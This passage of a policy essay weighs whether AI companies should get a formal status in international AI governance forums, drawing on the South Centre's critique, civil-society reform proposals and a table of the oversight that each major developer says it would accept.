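Much of the resistance comes from the Global South. In the 1970s and into the 1980s, developing countries used the General Assembly to seek more control over multinational companies. Those efforts had largely faded by the mid-1980s, but suspicion of the companies lasted, and it also extends to non-governmental organisations. In the early 2000s, developing countries complained that some of these organisations had a stronger voice at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund than many small states did.

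The spread of authoritarian government may further limit companies' access to international bodies. In 2024 the world had 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, according to figures Daugirdas cites, the first time since 2002 that autocracies outnumbered democracies. China has encouraged its companies to join technical bodies, but its 2021 crackdown on digital platforms wiped out about a trillion dollars of their market value. Democracies can act just as forcefully against companies, as the Pentagon did against Anthropic.

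The Council of Europe kept companies out of the meetings that drafted its AI convention, but it runs a digital partnership with them. McNeil quotes the Council's explanation that companies "provide and control the digital infrastructure".

Daugirdas is right about who controls entry to a forum, but the argument is less convincing about control of the technology. The United States can punish Anthropic because it buys the company's products and the company is subject to its laws. Kenya and Estonia can vote to remove the company from a UN meeting, but that would not give them access to its models or any say in their release. For most countries, taking away a seat is a much weaker threat than those a company's home state can make.

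### A secretariat, a record of promises and shared sessions

Civil society groups have focused on how the summits are organised. Hickok and colleagues complain that the series has no governing framework, secretariat or coordinating body, so each host starts again and outside groups find out late how they can take part. They also want someone to track whether participants carry out their commitments from one summit to the next.

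A small permanent office with no power to impose penalties could publish the criteria for invitations and keep the list of signatories, which for the Seoul commitments is still a page on a British government website. It could also record which companies have published a safety framework, as METR and other outside researchers have done so far.

A summit secretariat would probably be hard to fund. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN created the Global Dialogue without any new money from its regular budget, so the Dialogue depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff. If AI companies paid for the secretariat, it would be checking the promises of its own funders. Hosts may also be reluctant to give up control of the guest list, which is one of the main attractions of hosting.

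Hickok and colleagues' other main idea is "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together instead of meeting separately. In a shared session, a human rights group could answer a company's claim before ministers accepted it. This would be worth trying, but it would do little if the real negotiation took place informally afterwards.

At the Geneva meeting described in *Governing AI Together*, 70 of the 180 participants came from civil society and 17 from industry. Participants asked for clear selection criteria and complained that multilateral forums do not explain how they use contributions. An organiser could address that complaint by publishing a short table of the main proposals with the reason for accepting or rejecting each.

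These reforms would also help companies, especially those that hosts do not already know. They are mostly meant to improve the process for everyone before ranking the participants, unlike the two-track plan of Velasco and colleagues, which would make the leading developers observers.

### Does a formal status legitimise private power?

*Multistakeholderism* (2023), a paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argues broadly against giving companies a larger role. It identifies six dangers for developing countries, including the loss of sovereignty, the outsourcing of global governance, and a narrowing of policy to options that can earn a commercial return. It also objects to calling governments and companies equivalent "stakeholders", because the word hides a legitimate difference between those who govern and those who have an interest in the outcome.

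Camelli and de Mooij, who support a seat for companies, share part of this worry. They warn that smaller states could end up negotiating with firms that have turned their technical advantage into political influence. A title such as "observer" could make this worse, since a company could cite it whenever a government wanted to meet without industry.

Although companies' status is undefined, hosts have repeatedly seated their executives beside heads of government without publishing any conditions. This gives companies the prestige that critics fear, without the duties that a formal status could include.

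A written status can also answer the complaint about vague language. The ITU constitution distinguishes member states from sector members and lists different rights for each, which is much clearer than inviting "all relevant stakeholders". The risk that policy will become narrower is harder to remove. If companies help choose the agenda, subjects that threaten their revenue may never reach it. Geith's *The Institutional Design of International Organizations in the Global Governance of AI* argues that firms' technical expertise gives them considerable influence over how international organisations are designed. Companies might therefore also shape the rules on their own status.

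IISD's *Three key principles for fairer and more effective private sector involvement* gives a more positive example of consulting business. The Committee on World Food Security's principles for responsible investment in farming followed more than two years of consultation with companies, governments, civil society and researchers. IISD argues that officials need to know what would work in practice because private actors are often key to carrying out new rules. Officials can learn this by consulting companies before drafting, without having them present when governments settle the text.

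The South Centre's objections are therefore strong against the "equal footing" that the trade association CCIA requested for the Global Dialogue, but much weaker against a more limited status. Under that status, a developer could give evidence and answer questions but would have to disclose its interests, and governments would decide the agenda and final wording.

### Would duties keep companies away?

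A company can avoid a forum's duties by not attending. Several frontier developers did not appear on the UN's list of prominent guests at the first Global Dialogue, which required very little of them, so a more demanding forum could attract even fewer. The Carnegie Council says that when forums cannot enforce anything, powerful governments and companies pick the forums that suit them or retreat to more exclusive gatherings such as Davos to make the real decisions.

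The companies' own proposals suggest that they do not object to every duty. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, four of the five developers they studied support some form of audit, testing or licensing:

| Company | What it would accept |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A government agency with power to test models and block dangerous releases |
| OpenAI | Independent audits, and a stronger government testing centre |
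| Google | Annual audits, and self-certification to an industry-funded body under government supervision |
| Microsoft | Licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them, in a plan from 2023 |
| Meta | Giving the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, but no review before release |

These are mostly proposals for American law, under which every competitor would face the same rule. A duty that applied only to companies attending a summit would put them at a disadvantage against those that stayed away. A company may also support a law because it expects Congress to take years to pass one, or because it hopes to influence the details.

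Experience at other international bodies is mildly encouraging, because businesses there accept obligations in return for something they value. Companies pay to join the ITU to influence standards that affect their products, and business associations accept disclosure at WHO to be heard there. At Seoul, by contrast, companies kept their place on the list whether or not they published a safety framework, so the duty was easy to accept and they lost little by ignoring it.

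Governments could make a status more attractive by reserving the leaders' session for companies that meet its conditions. That would work only if successive hosts applied the rule even to companies they badly wanted to include. Governments could also put the most important duties into national law, so that leaving the forum would not release a company from them. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly argues, about a new AI accord in the United States, that industry self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

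The UN could start with a lighter requirement, such as a public declaration of each company's interests. The second Global Dialogue is scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Its organisers already ask company employees for a nomination letter, and they could ask for the declaration on the same form. A developer that refused would have to explain why it would not disclose a page of information in order to take part.
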